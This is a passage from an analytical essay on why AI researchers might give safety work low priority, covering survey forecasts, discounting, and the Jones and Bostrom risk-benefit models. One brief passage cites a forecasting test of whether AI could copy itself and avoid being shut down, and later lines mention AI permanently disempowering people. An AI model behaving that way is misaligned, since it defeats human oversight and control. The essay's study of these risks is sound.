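Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be overcrowded, but nobody had set foot there yet, and he did not see how to work on the problem productively.

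The serious point behind the joke is that safety engineering usually starts from a design. To stop a bridge from swaying, an engineer needs to know its span and materials. In 2016 nobody knew how anyone would build high-level machine intelligence. The transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, dates from 2017. Someone who spent 2016 devising safeguards for the game-playing programs then in the news might have found a few years later that much of the work no longer applied.

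Later researchers will also have systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so they can run experiments where their predecessors had to rely on theory. AI itself may do some of the work. A researcher who spends twenty years on other problems in AI can still switch when the design of the dangerous systems becomes clear, and bring what she has learned.

Academic caution made researchers more willing to wait. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how far apart academics and futurists were about a decade ago. AI researchers had a reputation for overpromising, which had led to the periods known as "AI winters", and the field had become cautious, preferring rigorous results to predictions. A researcher trained in that culture could believe the danger was real and still doubt that anyone could do respectable research on machines nobody could describe.

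### Replies to the case for waiting

Stuart Russell answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, the world would start preparing at once, because nobody could say in advance how long the preparations would take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison left out the most important fact about AI, that people are spending enormous sums to make it more capable. In his view, a fairer comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what the settlers would breathe.

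The asteroid comparison shows that a danger being far off is, by itself, a poor reason to put off work. It is a weaker answer to the argument that nobody yet knows how future AI will be designed. Astronomers could measure the asteroid's mass and course, so engineers would know what they had to deflect, while AI researchers in 2016 had nothing comparable to measure.

Another weakness of the Mars comparison is that settlers would see overcrowding build up over decades, whereas AI might not give as much warning. Waiting is much safer if it does. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The typical respondent expects some time between machines that match people and machines that far surpass them, which supports waiting. But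 a 10% chance of having two years or less is still a large risk to accept deliberately.

The warning may also not reach everyone. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 17 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. A university researcher who plans to change direction when the danger becomes visible might learn of it long after the companies do.

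Some research also has to happen in sequence. Someone has to state a problem clearly before anyone can look for a method. The method then needs testing, the tests reveal failures, and companies have to adopt the methods that work. If there are five such steps and each takes four years, the whole job takes twenty years, however many people join near the end. On this view, the early steps should start now even if the later ones have to wait until the AI systems are designed. The strength of this argument depends on how long the sequence is, which is a guess. If experiments on nearly finished systems can answer most of the questions within months, starting early matters less.

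The last reply is that nobody knows how long the wait would be. The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of existing by 2026 and a 50% chance by about 2061. Alexander noticed that several respondents were practically certain it would exist by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising the surveyed opinion as a range, from a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations becomes feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103.

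A 10% chance of early arrival does less damage to the case for waiting than it may seem. Suppose a researcher can give a year to the problem either now or in ten years, and there is a 10% chance that the dangerous system arrives in between. If it arrives after that, a year of work done later achieves three times as much as a year done now. If it arrives before that, the postponed year achieves nothing. Count the good done by a year of work now as 1 if the system arrives late and as $x$ if it arrives early. Working now is better when

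$$0.1x + 0.9 \times 1 > 0.9 \times 3$$

which means that $x$ has to be greater than 18. Work done now probably would be worth more if the system arrived early, because few people would have prepared for it, but eighteen times more is a lot to ask. With a 50% chance of arrival during the wait, $x$ only has to be greater than 2. So the case for waiting can survive a small chance of early arrival, and it weakens quickly as that chance grows.

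A sensible policy of waiting also needs a rule for when to stop. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, recommend setting triggers for action in advance. One of their examples is AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND researchers checked and revised it.) They add that defence planners do not wait to agree on the probability of a war before preparing for one. They would let some policies, such as help for workers who lose their jobs, wait for events, but would tie safety measures to what AI systems can do. The trigger in Ng's comparison is obvious, since everybody would notice people landing on Mars, but researchers who intend to wait for AI have to decide what their trigger would be.

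### Forecasters who expected the harm centuries later

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity with a smaller study of why people disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the study an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people on opposing sides work together to find out what divides them. Of the 22 participants, eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two specialists. The other eleven were concerned specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31.

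The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the one in the AI Impacts surveys because it excludes a prosperous world in which people had permanently lost power to machines.

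The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain why they stayed so far apart.

The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so the date at which powerful AI would arrive doesn't explain their disagreement either. The two groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

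The sceptics did expect serious harm later. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and counted a wider set of disasters, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics' median probability was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. The wider definition accounts for some of the jump from 0.12%. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, the part before 2100 would be

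$$0.30 \times \frac{77}{1{,}000} \approx 0.023$$

or 2.3%, which is still about nineteen times their forecast for an existential catastrophe. They must have thought the first decades safer than the later centuries, or the milder disasters much likelier than extinction, or both.

Someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 has a very good reason to wait, but several sceptics placed most of the danger centuries away and still did not dismiss it. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Rosenberg and colleagues report that many of the sceptics regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high. There were only eleven sceptics, and they were mostly superforecasters, not AI researchers.

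The study also gives a reason to doubt that waiting until 2030 will produce agreement. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. One of the most useful tests participants found was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities seemed to matter even less.

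### Whether priorities moved with the dates

If researchers held back from prioritizing safety mainly because the danger seemed far off, they should have given it a higher priority as the forecast dates came closer. The AI Impacts surveys allow a rough test of this. The first row of the table gives the year by which the combined forecast put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence. The third row gives the corresponding year for full automation of labor, the version of the question that asks about occupations. The figures come from Grace and colleagues and, for 2024, from Portfolio.

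| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence: 50% date | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years from the survey to that date | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| Full automation of labor: 50% date | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want society to prioritise AI safety research more | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

Most of the rise in support came before the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence moved much. Between 2016 and 2022, support rose by 20 percentage points, while that date moved by one year and the predicted date for full automation of labor moved 26 years further away. Between 2022 and 2024, the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence came 18 years closer, and support rose by 3 percentage points.

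The first two surveys were six years apart, so the same calendar date was nearer in 2022 than in 2016. But the timing doesn't fit an explanation based on distance, even if distance is measured by the length of the wait. By 2022, support had already risen by 20 of its eventual 23 points, while the wait had shortened by only 7 of its eventual 27 years.

The clearest comparison is between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Between them, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI. Respondents in 2023 put the date 13 years earlier than those in 2022 had, but the share wanting more safety research barely changed, from 69% to 70%.

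The test has weaknesses. Different people answered in each round, and the list of venues was longer from 2023. Because of the wording, the sense of urgency could also have risen while support stayed steady. If safety research grew between surveys, a person who said "more" in 2024 was asking for a higher total than one who said "more" in 2022.

How researchers rate alignment work against other AI work would be a better measure, because it concerns what they should do now. The share of respondents who rated alignment work as more valuable also rose sharply, from about 8% in 2016 to about 27% in 2022, while the forecast date barely changed. In 2023, after the date had moved much closer, respondents still did not generally rate alignment work above other problems. Portfolio's account of the 2024 survey does not include a figure for this question, so it is unclear whether the latest shift in dates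 changed the rating.

Something other than the forecast dates must have changed researchers' minds between 2016 and 2022. Safety research may have become more familiar, or newcomers to the field may have brought different opinions. Alexander noted in 2017 that earlier studies found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and expecting it to be dangerous, so it is unsurprising that forecast dates and priorities did not change together.

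Few respondents seem to have been thinking of a danger that is still several centuries away. In 2023 their mean probability of an extinction-level outcome was 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% with no time limit, which suggests that they put nearly nine tenths of the danger within a century. This sets them apart from the sceptics in the Rosenberg study. A researcher can still consider sixty or eighty years too far ahead to be worth planning for.

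### Forecasts in late 2026

Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, depending on the method and on how advanced AI is defined. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, which is less demanding than beating them at every task. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts made with several methods have moved earlier. The central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on trends in computing power are now in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

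The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a narrower milestone, an AI model that succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030. The median superforecaster expected it by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model on METR's benchmark had an 80% success rate only on tasks that take about an hour and a half.

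AI researchers are split on how near AGI is. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian technology site Playtech, gives the results of an October 2026 poll of 103 of them by the publication Cybernews. About two thirds considered AGI either present or at most five years away: 22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, so these answers are not comparable with the AI Impacts dates. The sample was also small, and the poll may have attracted people with strong opinions.

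Some specialists no longer describe the danger as distant. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But in the interviews with 25 leading researchers, those at universities were more sceptical of explosive progress than those at the leading companies.

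Researchers who decided in 2016 to wait ten years for better tools have now waited that long, and they were right that the tools would come. They took a 10% risk that high-level machine intelligence, by the surveys' demanding definition, would arrive first, and it did not. They can now study systems that nobody could have described in 2016. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* argues that so many capabilities are already present that researchers no longer need to speculate much. By the reasoning that once favoured waiting, many of them should now start.

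Ng's argument still has some force for researchers who think that dangerous systems will work quite differently from today's, because in their view the design is still unknown. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. But a breakthrough can come at any time, and on the 2024 forecast, a researcher who waits until 2042 to start work accepts an even chance that high-level machine intelligence will arrive first.

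## The view that the losses count for less, or that the benefits outweigh them

A researcher can sincerely put the chance of extinction at 5%, expect the danger within her own lifetime, and still disagree with her colleagues about how much it matters. In the formula for the value of added effort, the disagreement would be about $L$, the size of the loss, or $d$, the discount factor. She may think that deaths decades from now matter less than deaths today, or that no one loses anything if future generations are never born. Or she may count the loss in full and believe that the benefits AI could bring people, above all to their health, justify the risk.

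Economists and philosophers have worked out these positions in detail, but there is little evidence that survey respondents reason this way. None of the AI Impacts questions described so far concerns discount rates or people not yet born. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts about their disagreement over the risk itself, not about how people who agree on the risk weigh it. The arguments below could justify giving the risk a low priority, whether or not they explain the survey rankings.

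### What discounting does to a 5% risk

Someone who discounts the future at a rate $\rho$ a year gives a loss that is $t$ years away the weight

$$d = \frac{1}{(1+\rho)^t}$$

A 5% chance of losing 8 billion lives means 400 million deaths in expectation. If the catastrophe would come 25 years from now and the discount rate is 3%, those deaths weigh as much as

$$\frac{400{,}000{,}000}{1.03^{25}} \approx 191{,}000{,}000$$

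deaths today. Discounting has roughly halved the loss. Of the two researchers in the earlier example, the hopeful one thought that joining the problem would save 80,000 lives and the gloomy one thought it would save 80. At 3% those figures become about 38,000 and 38. To bring even the gloomy figure down to a single life, the discount rate would have to be about 19% a year, far above the few percent that economists normally use. Ordinary discounting therefore cannot make the risk negligible if it is a few decades away.

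It has a much larger effect on later generations. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued for a thousand years after the date of the catastrophe, extinction would prevent 130 billion lives. Discounted to that date at 3% a year, all births from then on, however long humanity lasts, add up to only

$$\frac{130{,}000{,}000}{0.03} \approx 4.3 \text{ billion}$$

lives, or about half as many as are alive now. So a researcher who discounts at 3% has little use for the argument that extinction is uniquely bad because of the vast number of people who might have lived. She still has to reckon with the deaths of everyone alive.

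### Three reasons to discount

A rate such as 3% usually combines three different reasons for giving the future less weight:

$$\rho = \text{pure time preference} + \text{yearly chance of not being there} + \eta g$$

Pure time preference means caring less about something merely because it happens later. The second term covers the chance that nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit. In the third, $g$ is the yearly growth of income and $\eta$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If $\eta$ is 1 and incomes grow by 2% a year, growing wealth accounts for two of the three percentage points.

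Growing wealth is a good reason to discount money, because a thousand dollars will do less for a rich descendant than for a poor person today. But the descendant's wealth doesn't make her death a smaller loss, so this part of the discount rate should not apply to lives. If only the remaining 1% applies, the 400 million expected deaths in the example still count as much as about 312 million deaths today.

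Future lives can be discounted for the chance that humanity will already have ended, but that chance is small over a few decades. In his 2006 review of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance each year that humanity would end. At that rate, a loss 25 years away counts for about 2.5% less.

That leaves pure time preference, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit attacked in their 1992 essay *Against the Social Discount Rate*. Nobody thinks a death matters less for every mile it is from the person deciding, and Cowen and Parfit saw no better reason to discount it for every year. Small yearly reductions also compound, so at 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years. They asked the reader to imagine dying of cancer at 21 because Cleopatra had wanted a second dessert. An ancient Egyptian planner using a constant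 discount rate could have approved that exchange.

Defenders of pure time preference point out that people do care more about the near future, and that a democratic government answers to living voters. Cowen and Parfit replied that what voters want and what is right are separate questions. A more troubling argument is that if every future person counts equally and there will be very many of them, each generation might have to give up most of its income for its successors. Kenneth Arrow and other economists have therefore supported some pure time preference. But one can limit how much a generation must sacrifice without claiming that later lives matter less.

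The last defence is that people owe more to those close to them. Parents may put their children ahead of strangers, and a generation may perhaps put its own children ahead of people born in the year 3000. Cowen and Parfit accepted some of this. But such ties do not weaken by a fixed percentage each year, and they justify withholding a benefit more easily than causing harm. A danger 25 years away also threatens researchers' own children and probably the researchers themselves.

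Thorstad (2023) notes in *High risk, low reward* that many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify. Even someone who accepts a rate of a few percent a year has a reason to neglect only the distant future, not the next few decades.

### People who would never be born

A *person-affecting view* holds that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction would prevent billions of births, but people who are never born do not suffer or miss anything, so on this view their absence is not a loss, even if future lives are not discounted.

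Parfit's best-known thought experiment compares a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill 80 million more. On a person-affecting view, those 80 million deaths are more or less the whole difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent everything that humanity might have gone on to do.

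Person-affecting views fit the common belief that nobody has a duty to have children just because the children would be happy. The main difficulty for these views is that large decisions change who is born. If a reckless energy policy leaves the world poisoned in 200 years, it will also have changed which couples met and when they conceived. The people living then would not have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the reckless policy was not worse for them, but most people still think it was wrong.

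A person-affecting view does not resolve the puzzle about priorities, however this dispute is settled. The estimates of 400 million expected deaths, and of 80 or 80,000 lives saved by each researcher, included only people now alive. If the catastrophe is 25 years away, the view also covers children born before then, who will exist whether or not it happens. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis, the method governments use for roads and hospitals, already implies much more spending on catastrophic risks. They think the case for preventing catastrophe does not depend on longtermism, which is roughly the view that the best thing people can do now is to benefit the far future.

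Person-affecting views give much more relative weight to the benefits AI might bring to people who are already alive.

### What risk is worth taking for growth and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. In his first model, society can run an advanced AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use makes everyone's consumption grow at a rate $g$ and carries a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. It is best to continue until

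$$v = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

where $v$ is the value people put on a year of life, as a multiple of what they consume in a year. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so $v$ is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk, $g/\delta$ is 10 and the gamble is worth starting. At a 2% yearly risk it is 5, which is already below 6, and society should not run the AI at all.

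How long to run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. Jones measures this with a coefficient of risk aversion, $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and the best policy is to stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

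The second model is closer to the AI Impacts questions, because the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. Jones calculated the highest one-off risk worth taking in several cases. In some, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth at once | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
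|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With $\gamma$ at 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk. On the scale Jones uses, an average American's well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would raise it by a sixth. Someone who would otherwise stay at 6 forever could accept a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But ordinary growth would move people towards the ceiling anyway, which in this case halves the acceptable risk.

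The benefit of longer life has no such ceiling, because a year of life gained and a year of life lost are the same kind of thing. A large fall in ordinary deaths can therefore offset a large chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2 or 3 and AI also halves the death rate, longer lives justify most of the acceptable risk. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, wealth alone justifies most of it.

If AI brings only wealth, someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept it when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and refuse it when $\gamma$ is 3. When $\gamma$ is 2, 5% is almost exactly the highest risk she should accept for 10% growth, and less than the highest she should accept for unlimited wealth. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should refuse it in both cases when $\gamma$ is 2 or more. If AI would also double life expectancy, both people should accept the risk in every case. Jones finds the results for $\gamma$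 of 1 or less unappealing, and economists usually work with higher values, so the case for accepting a 10% risk depends mainly on AI's benefits to medicine.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. Without medical gains, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discounting disappears. But with $\gamma$ at 3 and medical gains that halve deaths, less discounting raises it to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This odd result comes partly from how Jones adds up welfare. He treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is much worse, and counting it that way would lower every figure in the table.

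### Accepting the risk and paying to reduce it

The table compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that he left out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. His figures therefore cannot show that reducing the risk is a low priority. A society willing to accept a 30% risk would still be better off with 5%, and even better off with 1%. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow for pauses. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025 and found cases in which some pause is best.

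In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified, even with no weight on future generations.

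Suppose a national programme could remove a fifth of the risk of extinction. For someone who puts that risk at 5%, this is a reduction of one percentage point, which by a rough calculation is worth about 5% of GDP a year for twenty years. For someone who puts it at 10%, the reduction is two points, worth about 10% of GDP a year over the same period. A pessimistic researcher thinks that a thousand extra researchers would only reduce the risk from 5% to 4.999%. Even this would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total, which is $34 million for each extra researcher.

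Many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys may hold this view. In 2023 most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and most also wanted more safety research. They could think, without contradiction, that AI is worth the risk and that the world spends too little on making it safer.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a more radical case for accepting the risk. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make human extinction by AI a subject of serious debate. In the new paper, he deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine changes radically.

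His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. If it goes well, they might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if the probability $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't present this as a risk that society should accept, since the model leaves out a great deal, including the option of waiting. But the conclusion for a 5% risk does not depend on 1,400-year lives. A person with 40 years left would break even at 5% if success gave her about 42 years, and at 10% if it gave her about 44.

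The timing models are more useful, because they ask how long to wait while safety improves. Waiting makes the launch safer, but each year about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $k$ the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. On these assumptions it is best to wait until the risk has fallen to

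$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k}$$

and then launch. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is about 19%. Someone who puts the initial risk at 5% or 10% is already below it and should want an immediate launch. If safety work halves the risk each year, the threshold is about 3.4%, and she should want to wait about seven months from 5% or about 19 months from 10%. Discounting future years of life at 3% lengthens the wait from 5% by less than a month.

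Safety work may progress fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can test it. Bostrom therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets out eight scenarios for such a pause, in which someone who starts from a 5% risk should wait between zero and 3.6 months. Binder (2021) had reached a similar view in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity and worried that selfish actors would have reason to accept even more.

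These results leave out a lot that people care about. Averaging life expectancy obscures the conflict between the old and sick, who have little time to wait, and the young, who have much more to lose. Many people also want their children to outlive them and the world to continue, which a count of their own years doesn't measure. Bostrom leaves future generations for separate analysis and draws no policy conclusion from the models alone. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about AI, read Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

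The large benefits also make safety work more valuable, provided someone will build superintelligence anyway, because people would lose more if it went wrong. If success means another 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds an average of 14 years to the lives of everyone now alive. If success meant only the usual 40 more years, the same reduction would add less than five months.

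Bostrom's figures can support ranking safety work below other AI research. At a 5% risk, bringing the launch forward by a year would save as many years of life as removing about 2.3 percentage points of risk, if an earlier launch were no more dangerous. A thousand people working on capabilities would have to advance the date by about five months to match the hopeful researcher's thousand safety recruits, who remove one point, and by about four hours to match the gloomy researcher's thousand. So a researcher could reasonably prefer to speed AI up, but only if she expects enormous medical benefits, thinks safety work achieves very little, and thinks the speed itself adds almost nothing to the danger. The last of these is hard to believe if safety researchers need time.

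### If the danger never ends

People who do count future generations usually conclude that preventing extinction outweighs almost everything else. Thorstad argues that this conclusion sits badly with a high estimate of the risk. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value $v$, and every century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

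$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The more dangerous later centuries are, the less value there is in preventing a catastrophe in this one, because a later catastrophe may still destroy the future that was saved. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, compared with almost a thousand at 0.1%.

A reduction of $f$ in this century's probability of extinction is worth $fv/r$. If the risk is 5% in every century, removing one percentage point from the present one is worth

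$$\frac{0.01}{0.05}v = 0.2v$$

or about twenty years of human existence. If the risk is 10% in every century, the same reduction is worth ten years. A researcher who becomes more worried, and raises her estimate from 5% to 10%, should therefore value it half as much.

The usual reply is that the danger will not last. Humanity may be passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk falls to a low level. If the risk is 5% this century and 0.1% in each later one, removing one percentage point now is worth ten centuries, compared with twenty years if the risk stays at 5%. But the reply works only if the dangerous period is short. In one of Thorstad's cases, the risk is 20% a century at first and 0.1% afterwards. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, but less than half a century if it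 lasts for twenty.

Thorstad doubts that such a fall is coming. He finds the hope of growing wisdom too vague. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but new technology also creates new dangers, and settlements on Mars would give little protection against a hostile AI. A serious gap for this topic is that he does not consider whether AI itself might end the period, for example by helping humanity manage other threats. Survey respondents put most of the danger from AI within a century, which suggests that they see it as a transition to survive rather than a permanent condition, though they may still expect other dangers to continue.

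Uncertainty also helps the other side. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. Suppose a researcher thinks there is only a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 5% to 0.1% after this century, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 5%. Removing one point now is then worth

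$$0.1 \times 10v + 0.9 \times 0.2v = 1.18v$$

or about 118 years of human existence, almost six times as much as if she were sure the danger would last.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, but he allows that such work could still be quite valuable, sometimes when counting only people alive today. Even in his most pessimistic version of the 5% case, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth twenty years of life for the whole of humanity. A researcher could use his argument to reject the idea that extinction outweighs every other cause, but it would not justify ranking alignment work below an ordinary research project.

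### Whether survival is the main thing to improve

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, the philosopher William MacAskill, an early advocate of longtermism, made a different case against concentrating on survival. He argued that humanity could survive, and even live comfortably, but still achieve only a small part of what it might have. People might settle on mistaken values, mistreat animals or conscious machines on an enormous scale, or leave power permanently in a few hands.

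The expected value of the future is the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose humanity has a 95% chance of surviving, and the future would then be a tenth as good as it could be. The expected value is 9.5% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 95%, a gain 171 times as large.

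That ratio depends on the guess that the future will be only a tenth as good as it could be, and MacAskill's argument is partly a defence of such low guesses. On many ethical views, a world has to get several independent things right to come close to the best. If there are five such things and getting any one wrong halves the value, a society that gets all five wrong ends up with about 3% of what was possible. Someone who thinks most pleasant futures are about equally good will find the argument much weaker. The argument also compares the size of the two problems, not how much good one more researcher could do on either. Extinction is permanent, whereas later generations might undo any improvement in values or institutions that people make now.

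For an AI researcher, the two aims overlap. Extinction-level outcomes include a permanent loss of human power, so an AI system that pursues the wrong objective could cause one, and spoil the future, without killing anyone. A researcher who agrees with MacAskill might move from preventing extinction to studying how societies should share power over AI or how they should treat conscious machines. But that view gives her little reason to prefer ordinary AI research to either kind of work.

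She cannot freely combine MacAskill's argument with the others, either. If she dismisses extinction because future generations matter little, she also dismisses most of the reason to improve their world. Most of the value he hopes to gain belongs to people born long after this century. At a 3% discount rate, a life 200 years from now has less than 1/300 of the weight of a life today, and on a person-affecting view many of those people do not count at all.

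## The view that effort now would achieve little, or less than other work

A researcher can count every life that extinction would end and still think that working to prevent it would achieve almost nothing. *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 1986) gives a well-known defence of choosing problems by whether work on them might succeed. Richard Hamming had spent thirty years as a mathematician at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone system. Nobody there had worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although solving any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. Hamming denied that they were important problems, because nobody had a "reasonable attack", a way of working on them that might succeed.

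In the formula for the value of added effort, Hamming's point concerns $\Delta p$, the reduction in risk that the effort would bring.

His criterion seems to fit the 2023 answers about Russell's argument. Of the respondents, 54% called the alignment problem at least very important and 57% called it harder than other AI problems, but respondents did not generally rate it as more valuable to work on today. These answers are consistent if "important" meant large and "valuable to work on" meant having a reasonable attack. But a hard problem can still have a reasonable attack. For example, curing cancer is harder than most problems in medicine, and thousands of people have sensible ways to work on it.

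Hamming was also advising people who wanted to do Nobel-quality work. A partial result may count for little toward that goal, but it should be welcome to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. He also observed that great scientists keep in mind ten or twenty problems they cannot yet attack, and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them. He thought the average scientist spends almost all his time on problems he does not expect to be important. If that is true of AI researchers, alignment work doesn't have to be very promising to compare well with what they usually do.

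A researcher might give alignment work a low rating because they believe that nobody has a method, that ordinary engineering will solve the problem anyway, that enough people are already working on it, or that the remedy is political. AI Impacts had respondents answer on a single scale, so the ratings don't show how many people held each belief. The evidence for the four beliefs differs a good deal.

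### Whether anyone has a method

The belief that nobody had a method was easier to defend in 2016 than it is now. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system without writing down its objective. People watch pairs of short clips of the system and choose the behaviour they prefer. A separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the system's reward. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip, which would have been very hard to specify in code. Companies later made this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of training chatbots.

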